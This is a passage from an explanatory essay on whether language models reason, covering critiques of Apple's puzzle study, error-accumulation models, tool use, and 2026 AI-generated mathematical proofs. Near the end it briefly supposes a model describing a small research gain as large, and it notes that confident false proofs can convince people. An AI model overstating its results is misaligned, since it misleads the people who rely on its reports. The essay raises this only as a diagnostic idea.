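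Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models to write. The models had a limit of 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, the answer takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13. So the objection holds for 13 or more disks, which the revised paper leaves out, but it can't explain why models failed with eight disks, where the answer takes only about 2,600 tokens.

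Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that models were choosing to stop early. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may account for some failures, but it doesn't explain wrong moves, and with eight disks the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50.

When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, several models usually got it right, though there were only a few trials. Writing out that solution would take about 328,000 tokens. This shows that the models could produce a method that works for any number of disks. It isn't good evidence that they worked the method out, because the program is a standard programming exercise that they could have recalled.

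Another objection concerned Blocks World. The original prompt asked for a solution with the fewest moves, which can be much harder to find than any valid solution, although the scoring accepted any valid one. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the fewest moves.

#### Small errors that add up

The most serious objection is that a model can use the right method and still fail a long puzzle because of occasional slips. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, it will solve 73% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and almost none with ten. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so accuracy falls steeply even though the error rate per move stays the same.

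But a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results. A model that solves 95% of five-disk puzzles must get about 99.8% of moves right, and at that rate it would solve about 66% of eight-disk puzzles. The models did much worse, so they must have made more errors per move on larger puzzles.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. They propose that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier tokens build up as the task gets longer, and that the model makes a mistake when their total crosses a threshold. In the simplest version of their formula,

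accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate. Suppose that c is the number of moves and r is 0.0001 (a figure chosen for illustration). Accuracy is then almost 100% with five disks, 92% with six, 46% with seven, 14% with eight and 4% with nine. This looks like a sudden collapse, but nothing about the method has changed.

The full formula, tested on eight repetitive tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts, fitted well in most cases and failed completely in one. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many curves of this shape, so the fit is only moderate evidence for the proposed cause.

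Shojaee and colleagues replied to a related objection by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token. Its accuracy still collapsed, so unlucky random choices were not the main cause. The errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe remain a possible cause, because they affect the probabilities themselves.

Whether these slips count as failures to reason depends on the claim being tested. Writing out 255 moves for the Tower of Hanoi directly tests whether a model can carry out a long procedure without mistakes, but it is an auxiliary demand if the claim is only that the model can find a method. Apple's results are therefore good evidence that these models can't carry out long procedures without mistakes, and weak evidence that they can't find a method. Small errors can't easily explain why Claude went wrong within a few moves of starting River Crossing.

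### Reruns and newer models

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short. The model still failed at around eight disks, so long answers weren't the main problem. Small errors could still have caused the failure, since the whole solution needed as many correct moves as before.

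Their River Crossing results differed greatly from Apple's. Using only solvable puzzles, they found that Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, puzzles which have few valid solutions. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. They ran only ten trials of each puzzle, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

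In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) removed another demand, the need to keep track of the disks. Their model made one Tower of Hanoi move at a time through an interface that showed it the new position. This did not delay the collapse in its performance, which is better evidence that the model was choosing bad moves rather than just losing track of the disks.

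Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI about Apple's results. He called them "wrong", blamed a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The article gives no data for this, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the results.

Other studies of newer models have had mixed results. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds at Blocks World and that the number of intermediate tokens it produces increases in proportion to the complexity of the plan. The model also maintained its performance when the researchers disguised the problem, whereas GPT-4 had not. If Bubeck's "quirk" was the tendency to write less on harder puzzles, this result supports him, though it concerns another company's model.

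Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, report sharp collapses on nine puzzles with models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They assume that a model that reasons would get worse gradually, and that a sudden collapse indicates pattern matching. But they also explain that in the Tower of Hanoi, small errors in each step would compound into a sharp collapse, so the shape of the decline can't distinguish reasoning from pattern matching. Both models are older than GPT-5.5, so the study doesn't contradict Bubeck.

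Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 4.8 in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. The models had to find the next term of a hidden logical formula, given all the earlier terms and 32 examples. This requires canceling out the effect of the earlier terms on each example. The answer was always just three variables, so its length couldn't explain a failure.

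| Earlier terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

So at least one model newer than GPT-5.5 still collapses on a long computation when it can't run code. The task isn't one of Apple's puzzles, and Bubeck may have meant something narrower. With 255 earlier terms, the task takes about 4,000 small checks, and a solver that got each one right 99.9% of the time would finish without a mistake only 1.7% of the time.

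The two models could evidently write a program that solved the problem, but they couldn't reliably do the same work themselves. Koplow and colleagues tested this directly on two smaller models. After each had solved one step with a program, the researchers left the program in view but no longer let the model run it. On the next step, both models did no better than guessing.

Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to test reasoning, and they compare this to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. That is fair if the question is what a model can do alone. But a student who writes a correct program for a new kind of problem also shows some understanding of it. The formulas in Koplow's test were random, so the models can't have remembered the answers.

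### Believable conclusions

People's reasoning also depends on things that should be irrelevant. Consider the argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because cats need water too and aren't flowers. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, and more likely to reject a valid one when they don't. Psychologists call this a content effect.

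Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared people and language models on logical problems of this kind in 2022. Both did better when the logical answer agreed with everyday knowledge. This content effect therefore can't by itself show that a model doesn't reason, unless we also conclude that people don't.

The size of the effect can still be informative. In the riddle study, people sometimes looked for a trick that wasn't there, but most models did this much more often. Similar effects in people and models may also have different causes. A model could be biased towards believable conclusions because it learned from text by people with that bias, or because believable sentences are more probable as text.

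### Checks for a failed test

Before concluding that a model can't reason about a problem, testers should check whether it can read the problem. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, they could describe a position halfway through the puzzle and ask which disks can legally move. If the model often gets this wrong, its failure on the whole puzzle may have little to do with planning.

Researchers should also check that the model can write an answer of the required length. If a puzzle takes 255 moves to solve, they can give the model a correct list of the moves and ask it to copy the list. A model that can't copy the list couldn't be expected to produce it from scratch. If it copies the list perfectly but can't solve the puzzle, length isn't the main problem.

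The most informative check is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Voudouris and colleagues give an example from research on dogs. An experimenter hides a treat in a container, moves the container to a new place out of the dog's sight, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to find the treat, so early studies concluded that they lack object permanence. Later research found that the container distracted them, and that they do seem to have object permanence when tested in other ways.

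Removing an obstacle from a test can also remove the part of the problem that requires reasoning. If a model can look up a program that solves the puzzle, its success shows that it can find and run programs. Testers therefore need to decide beforehand which part of the work their claim is about and leave that part to the model.

Comparisons with people need equal conditions too, and Apple's study didn't include people. Someone who had to write out 255 moves without a board, and would fail for a single mistake, might well do badly. The same person would find it much easier with real disks to move, and the interface that Su and colleagues built gave their model a similar advantage.

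When a subject succeeds after an obstacle is removed, that success needs its own controls. Rane and colleagues describe how Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace tested whether macaques can tell how many shapes are in a picture. More shapes usually cover a larger area, so Brannon and Terrace kept the total area the same. But then the shapes were smaller in pictures that had more of them, so they varied the size as well. They ended up with seven sets of pictures, each ruling out a different way to succeed without a sense of number.

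Rane and colleagues also recommend the word "functional", which animal researchers use when they have established a behaviour but not its cause. Adult meerkats bring injured prey to young pups and do so less as the pups grow up. Researchers call this "functional teaching" because it works like teaching, whether or not the adults have any idea what the pups know. Similarly, a model that passes tests about other people's beliefs could be said to have a "functional theory of mind", a term that leaves open how it gets the answers.

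## What new proofs and discoveries show

Most tests of reasoning use problems whose answers the testers already know. When a model proves something that nobody had proved before, it can't have copied the answer from its training text, and a bad answer key can't explain the result. But a proof is a single success, often one of many attempts, and experimenters can't vary it as they would a riddle. Two proofs from 2026 have enough public detail to test the rival explanations.

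### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a better way to use the grid. A point in a large grid has 4 neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid until 5 becomes 1 therefore gives about 6n pairs. At distance √325 there are 24 neighbours, which gives about 12n. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs is about

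n^(1 + c/log log n)

where c is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement, and most experts agreed.

They were wrong. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had proved that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Nine mathematicians then published a shorter version of the proof (Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*). It works roughly like this:

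1. Treat each grid point as a complex number, and replace these numbers with a richer system in which every number has f complex coordinates instead of one.
2. Find many numbers in the system whose size is exactly 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of them to a point moves it by exactly one unit in each coordinate.
3. Take all the points in a bounded region and keep only one coordinate of each, which gives points in the plane. Points that differed by one of the special numbers are still one unit apart.
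4. Repeat this with larger and larger f.

There are at most A^f points, and twice the number of unit pairs is at least B^f, where A and B do not depend on f. If B is greater than A, the exponent is at least about log B / log A, which stays above 1 as f grows.

In the example that Alon and colleagues work out, δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the extra factor n^δ reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Will Sawin, one of those colleagues, soon found a construction with a δ of 0.014, and Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, mentions a later claim of 0.034.

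OpenAI found the proof while testing a new general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. The company says it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it software to search through proof strategies. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and people then improved the write-up with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof before announcing it. Others have since translated it into Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The version in *Beyond the Library* (2026) has 14,831 lines, and an independent one has about 33,000. Both assume the same two older theorems without proving them.

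### The Unique Games Conjecture

The second problem is about equations such as x − y = 3, in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. If all the equations can hold at once, a solution is easy to find, because choosing any value for one variable determines the variables connected to it. But if only 99% of them can hold at once, this method soon uses an equation that the best solution doesn't satisfy, and the error carries over to every value computed from it.

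Subhash Khot conjectured that, on a large enough clock, it is NP-hard even to find values that satisfy 1% of such equations. NP-hard means that a fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for thousands of others, none of which has a known fast method. The conjecture matters to people who would settle for a good solution instead of a perfect one. Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard* gives the example of chip design and explains that, for many such problems, nobody knew how good a solution a fast method could find. Prasad Raghavendra showed that if Khot was right, a standard technique called semidefinite programming is the best fast method for a wide range of these problems (Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018)).

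OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, along with results on hundreds of other problems. The proof translates a problem known to be NP-hard into a system of these equations. Nearly all the equations can hold at once if the original problem has a solution, but hardly any can if it has none. The translation relies on a code, which is a redundant way of writing a proposed solution, and a test that detects false ones. A correct encoding has to pass the test almost every time.

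The new parts of the model's proof are the code and its test. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes a kind of random noise that rarely changes the result for an honest encoding but exposes the patterns that the proof needs to exclude. In 2018, other researchers proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose but couldn't fit them into a complete proof. The model's proof keeps a simpler test and changes the noise so that an existing theorem applies without modification.

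Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, called this a "completely new bizarre code" on the night of the release (Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*). She spent weeks studying the proof with Khot and other experts, and by the end of October she was describing the code as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is standard among specialists.

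Aaronson reports that the proofs came from OpenAI's latest internal model, not from a special system like the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI tried the model on about 4,000 problems and used about three hours of heavy computing for each problem solved. Xie adds that the model worked on the Unique Games Conjecture as a step towards a different problem it had been given.

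The Lean version of this proof covers the full statement and proves the main earlier theorems it depends on. A Lean check establishes that the conclusion follows, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, as Bill Gasarch points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Confirming this is usually much less work than reading the proof.

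### Recall and the familiar answer

A model's proof rules out recall only if the proof is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found solutions that were already in print (Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*). A problem can be listed as open because nobody has noticed the published solution. An overlooked solution is not a plausible explanation for either 2026 proof. The mathematician Noga Alon believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit distance problem, and Moshkovitz is unlikely to have missed a proof of a conjecture she had spent years on.

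The unit distance proof also resembles the tests in which the right answer is improbable. Erdős repeated for decades that his conjecture was true, so the training text mostly favoured the wrong answer. A model that followed that text would have tried to prove the conjecture, but Arul Shankar, who studied the model's intermediate tokens, reports that most of them were attempts to find a counterexample. He suggests that the model may have good intuition or may just be inclined to try constructions.

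### Recombining known arguments

Recombination is much harder to exclude. Most ingredients of the unit distance proof were already in the literature. Mathematicians had used similar sequences of number systems to build codes and pack spheres, and the method for finding numbers of size 1 resembles an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. According to Alon and colleagues, letting the number of coordinates grow is a new ingredient.

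That step was less obvious than it looks now. Sawin explains that replacing the ordinary grid with any one richer number system, and using larger and larger regions, gives exactly Erdős's old bound. The natural first experiment therefore suggests that the choice of system doesn't matter. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to find a counterexample using systems with a limited number of coordinates. He had thought of letting the number of coordinates grow, but found it a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

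The pieces also had to fit together quantitatively. In the original proof, making the number system more complicated causes a loss that grows roughly like e^(cℓ log ℓ), where ℓ is the number of primes used to build it. The gain is about 2^t, where t counts another set of primes and can grow like ℓ², so the gain exceeds the loss once ℓ is large enough. A proof that merely resembled the wording of earlier papers would probably have failed here, since that wording doesn't guarantee a large enough gain. Alon and colleagues call this part "unnecessarily subtle", because a published theorem allows t to be arbitrarily large for a fixed ℓ. If the model had been stitching together published results, we might have expected it to use that theorem. It may instead have adapted a weaker version of the published argument, which still involves working out what the problem needs.

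The mathematician Timothy Gowers offers a way to measure how far a proof is from what experts already know. Imagine giving an expert hints such as "look for a counterexample". If the shortest sufficient list of hints takes k bits to write down, and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possible lists. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs a fairly short list, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related problem of Erdős's needed a longer one. On this measure, a model that could explore a thousand times as many lists as a person would gain only about 10 bits. This would explain why models do especially well on problems that need wide knowledge and patience but few surprising ideas.

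Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a suitable group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for it as they spent reading the model's proof. Nobody had a reason to assemble that group. Her comment makes the achievement seem less exceptional, but she is comparing the model with experts who would have found the counterexample by reasoning. Shankar was more impressed, and wrote that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

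The Unique Games proof is stronger evidence of invention, though even there the distinction between inventing a method and combining known ones is unclear. Xie classifies a device as new if a search found no precedent for it, even when all its parts are classical. The Unique Games code meets that standard, while many of the other 37 groups of results Xie examined combine established methods. These judgments are provisional because they came from AI readings. The manuscripts can also make a device look newer than it is. One on plasma physics omits an earlier paper that the summary of the model's reasoning cites six times.

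Moshkovitz's two descriptions of the code may differ partly for the same reason. An idea can look alien until someone finds the right comparison, and then it looks like a variation on a familiar one. Human mathematics often looks like this too. Recombination is therefore a poor alternative explanation to reasoning. To combine known arguments into a valid new one, a model has to correctly identify which parts fit together and what is missing, and that depends on the content of the problem.

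### Many attempts and a checker

Kambhampati's explanation gives checking a larger role. He told Quanta Magazine that mathematics and code give unusually clear training signals because a proof is either correct or not. On his account, a model can learn from enough examples what proof steps look like and combine such steps into a plausible proof. Something else can then verify the proof, so the model doesn't need a general procedure that it applies reliably.

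As the pass@k experiments showed, repeated attempts can make a rare success likely. If one attempt in a thousand produces a valid proof, 5,000 attempts will produce at least one 99.3% of the time. If a checker rejects every bad proof, the user sees only the valid ones. But the checker only filters proofs, so the model must still have a realistic chance of producing a valid one. If a proof requires 50 choices, each with one correct option out of ten, and the model picks at random, each attempt has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of success, and no realistic number of attempts would make success likely.

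The October figures make luck an unlikely explanation. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and reported results, some of them partial solutions, on 372 groups of problems. If the chance of success had been one in a thousand per problem, we would expect about four successes. The model may have made many false starts in the three hours spent on a problem, but it must have produced good candidates fairly often.

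How much a proof shows about a language model depends on what other software helped produce it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses the proof checker Lean as part of its system, so its successes show what the model and checker can do together and are weaker evidence about the model alone. The unit distance proof is stronger evidence about the model because, by OpenAI's account, the model ran without a search system around it. Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians who studied the proof, says the original version was completely valid. Errors compound over a long proof, so the model must either make very few or catch most of them itself.

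A checker may still have shaped the model during training, as Kambhampati suggests. That would explain where the ability came from, but the ability could still be reasoning. His hypothesis is more useful as a prediction that models will do much worse on tasks where nothing can check their work.

Bubeck, by contrast, reads the same proof as evidence that the model reasons as a human would. The intermediate tokens give this reading some support. Shankar describes the model running quickly through ideas from many areas, then developing the crucial one methodically. At one point it wrote that "number fields deserve a closer look". Such text may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its result, but it would be surprising if a proof this long did not depend on it at all.

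"As a human would" is the weaker part of Bubeck's claim. Tsimerman and Bloom both think the model's advantage may be that it persists with approaches people find too unpromising or too confusing. But the working definition doesn't require reasoning to resemble ours. It is hard to explain how a model could solve hundreds of open problems across mathematics without steps that work on unfamiliar problems. The proofs are much weaker evidence of how reliable those steps are. Daniel Litt points out that the best autonomous results have come from running models through whole lists of problems, and Wood warns that readers don't see all the times a model claimed a proof and was wrong.

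### Research without a quick check

Kambhampati's prediction has some support from research on AI itself. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors judged the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the judges rejected both pieces of research. Two cases are very few, and the judges had already answered the question in their own way. Still, the agents did well on the engineering, where a program either runs or doesn't, and badly on the open-ended research.

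Failures like these don't by themselves show whether Kambhampati's reading or Bubeck's is right, because open-ended research is hard for people too. Suppose a model tries to invent a new way of training other models and achieves only a small part of the best human method's gain. Testing each idea takes an expensive experiment, whereas a mathematician can often find a flaw in a proof just by reading it, so the low score could have several causes. It would be more revealing if the model described its small gain as large. A model that understands its own evidence well should be able to report the gain accurately, even if it can't find a better method.

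### When the process matters

Mitchell compares reasoning models with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold relies on very complex statistical associations that nobody fully understands, but its predictions seem to work. A biologist who can test a predicted shape in the laboratory doesn't need to know whether the program reasoned.

The same is true of a theorem with a complete Lean proof. In October OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe most of the fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. Five physicists checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and accepted the result. They also said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). Their acceptance was reasonable because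 it didn't depend on trusting the model. People may still want to read the written proof to learn new techniques.

The success rate is crucial when proofs can't be checked. Suppose that a model wrote a confident proof for each of 4,000 problems and 372 of the proofs were right. A mathematician with a perfect checker could pick out the 372 new theorems, but a reader who trusted a proof chosen at random would have about a 91% chance of being wrong. The October release contained at least one incorrect proof. A result on the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, was retracted because of a sign error. Wood expects that it will often be easier for a model to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

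Most questions outside mathematics have no equivalent of Lean. A doctor can't run a program to confirm a diagnosis, and may not find out for months whether it was right. People then have to rely on evidence about how the model gets its answers and how often it has been right on similar cases. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture provides little evidence of either. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that he wants a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning.
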